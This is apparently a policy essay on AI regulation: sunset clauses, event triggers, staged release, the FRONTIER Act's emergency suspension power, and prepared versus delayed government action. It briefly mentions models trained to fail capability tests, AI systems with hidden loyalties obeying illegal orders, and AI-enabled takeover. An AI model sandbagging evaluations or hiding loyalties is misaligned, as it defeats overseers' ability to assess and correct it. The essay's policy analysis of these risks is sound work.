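An expiry date ends a law unless legislators vote to renew it. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be worth 2 or −3 a year, and legislators will learn which after its first year. If the rule is permanent and matters for ten years, it loses 5 on average. If it expires after one year, it loses 0.5 on average in that year, and legislators then renew it only if it is worth 2 a year. The remaining nine years are worth 9 on average, so the total is 8.5.

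Waiting a year without the rule would be worth slightly more, 9, if legislators learned just as much. But if they could learn only by having the rule in force, waiting would be worth nothing, because they would never have a reason to pass the rule. A temporary rule is therefore most attractive when having the rule in force produces the evidence, as with a reporting requirement.

The calculation assumes that legislators renew good rules. If they failed to renew four out of every ten good rules, the value of the temporary rule would fall from 8.5 to 4.9. Waiting carries the same risk, because it also requires legislators to pass a law later.

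Since people tend to leave laws as they are, it matters a great deal what happens to a law if legislators do nothing. An expiry date makes sense when keeping a rule too long would be worse than losing it too soon. An expiry date would be a poor choice for a register of AI chips, because if the register lapsed for two years, inspectors might never find the chips sold during that time. Legislators could instead set a date for reviewing the register but keep it running unless they voted to close it.

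A bipartisan draft bill that two members of the US House released in June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If federal rules had proved too weak, the states would have regained their powers when the ban expired, without another vote in Congress.

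Review triggers depend on events instead of dates. A law might require a new safety review whenever a developer reports a serious incident or a model passes a set test of hacking ability. Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then rules, which legislators pass in advance but take effect only when a specified condition is met. Such a rule places little burden on developers unless the condition occurs, and then it applies without months of debate.

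Staged release applies the same idea to a single model. A developer might first give the model to a few outside testers, then to companies that defend important software, then to paying customers. It can stop or go back at any stage because it still holds the weights. It would publish the weights last, if at all, because nobody can undo that. Security matters from the beginning, because anyone who steals the weights can use or publish them before the developer is ready to release the model more widely.

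### Who controls the power to stop AI?

A government that can halt dangerous AI could also misuse that power. For example, a president could suspend the models of uncooperative companies on safety grounds while letting a loyal company continue. The loyal company would then have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is one route to a takeover.

For this reason, Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They think the difficulty is clear from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But in a real emergency, people might want a government to be able to do the same things quickly, such as removing a company's AI from military systems or forcing it to change a model.

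The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would create a limited emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

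If a provisional order ran its full 45 days, keeping the suspension in place for a year would take four final findings. Suppose the developer challenges each one, and judges have an independent 30% chance of rejecting each unjustified finding. An unjustified suspension would then have a 24% chance of lasting the year. But if judges had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each justified finding, a necessary suspension would have about a 19% chance of ending too soon. More frequent reviews protect better against abuse but make it more likely that a dangerous model is released by mistake.

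The limits would do less to stop an official from protecting a friend. Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still do nothing. Congress would get regular reports on the use of the power, but it also needs to know when and why the Secretary declines to use it.

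The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so it offers little protection against a government that uses AI to entrench itself through lawful steps. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that limit. Better algorithms make it necessary to lower the limit. Officials could raise it without a new law, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower it.

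Courts can't restrain a government whose AI systems carry out illegal orders. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse such orders, with standard tests to measure whether they do. This would preserve some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide by disobeying. The tests would have to be independent of the government, and they might miss a hidden loyalty. The rule would also fail if the ruler could first change the law.

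### Acting before the threshold is visible

Preparation is useful only if governments eventually recognise when to act. Barnett warns that they may not, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether an AI system can start building dangerous successors by itself. He therefore wants governments to act early, whereas Winter and Bullock would save strict regulation until the need for it is clear. Yet Winter and Bullock also point out that institutions often fail to recognise rapid growth until it is too late. The International Energy Agency, for example, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

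A simple example can distinguish the benefit of preparing from the risk of waiting too long. Suppose AI now scores 100 on some scale of ability and gains 20 points a year, and the point of no return is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. A government needs two years to put a restriction into force if it is unprepared and three months if it is prepared.

| Government | Score when it decides to act | Score when the restriction takes effect | Chance that it is too late |
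|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, acts now | 100 | 140 | 40% |
| Unprepared, acts in a year | 120 | 160 | 60% |
| Prepared, acts in a year | 120 | 125 | 25% |
| Prepared, waits for strong evidence | 170 | 175 | 75% |

If a prepared government and an unprepared one decide at the same time, the prepared one faces much less risk. But it does worse if it waits for strong evidence while the unprepared one acts now. Being able to respond quickly can make waiting feel safer than it is, and there will nearly always be a reason to gather more evidence. Companies that oppose any restriction could also support "keeping options open" indefinitely, because it sounds responsible and requires almost nothing of them.

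One remedy is to decide in advance what will count as enough evidence. For example, a legislature could ban training runs above a certain size once an AI system passes a set test of doing AI research unaided, unless legislators vote to let the runs continue. Those runs would then stop if legislators did nothing. If the test proved to be bad, legislators could lift the ban, though it would have caused some delay. Developers might avoid running the test or train their models to fail it, so the government would need its own testers with access to unreleased models. This need is a strong reason to adopt much of Winter and Bullock's programme, even for people who think it doesn't go far enough.

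The trigger should also leave a margin for error. Britain's AI Security Institute told the government in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If tests could easily miss a dangerous ability, the restriction should take effect well before AI systems reach the level at which people expect to need it.

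### Policy at the end of 2026

Most AI safety laws so far, including those in California and New York, are about information. The European Union's AI Act requires more detailed documentation than the state laws, and some of it goes to regulators. Illinois passed a frontier model bill in 2026, shortly before a federal draft appeared. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

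Congress may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and set federal rules instead. That is much closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend than the ban the Senate rejected was. However, the published summary mentions no expiry date for the restriction on states, which would have expired after three years under the June draft. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, the states would have to wait for Congress to change them.

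*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal has become law. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

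International plans are at an earlier stage. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

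Two of these aims are close to Winter and Bullock's programme. The first may require some of Barnett's measures, since governments can't act against a secret project they can't find, but the announcement doesn't mention tracking chips or inspecting data centres. Britain also has limited influence over the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

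Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for costly restrictions, which could drive developers abroad if Britain acted alone, but less sense for reporting rules, which are cheap and would give Britain better information for the negotiations. The government already plans to require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and it could ask AI developers for similar reports without waiting for the G20.
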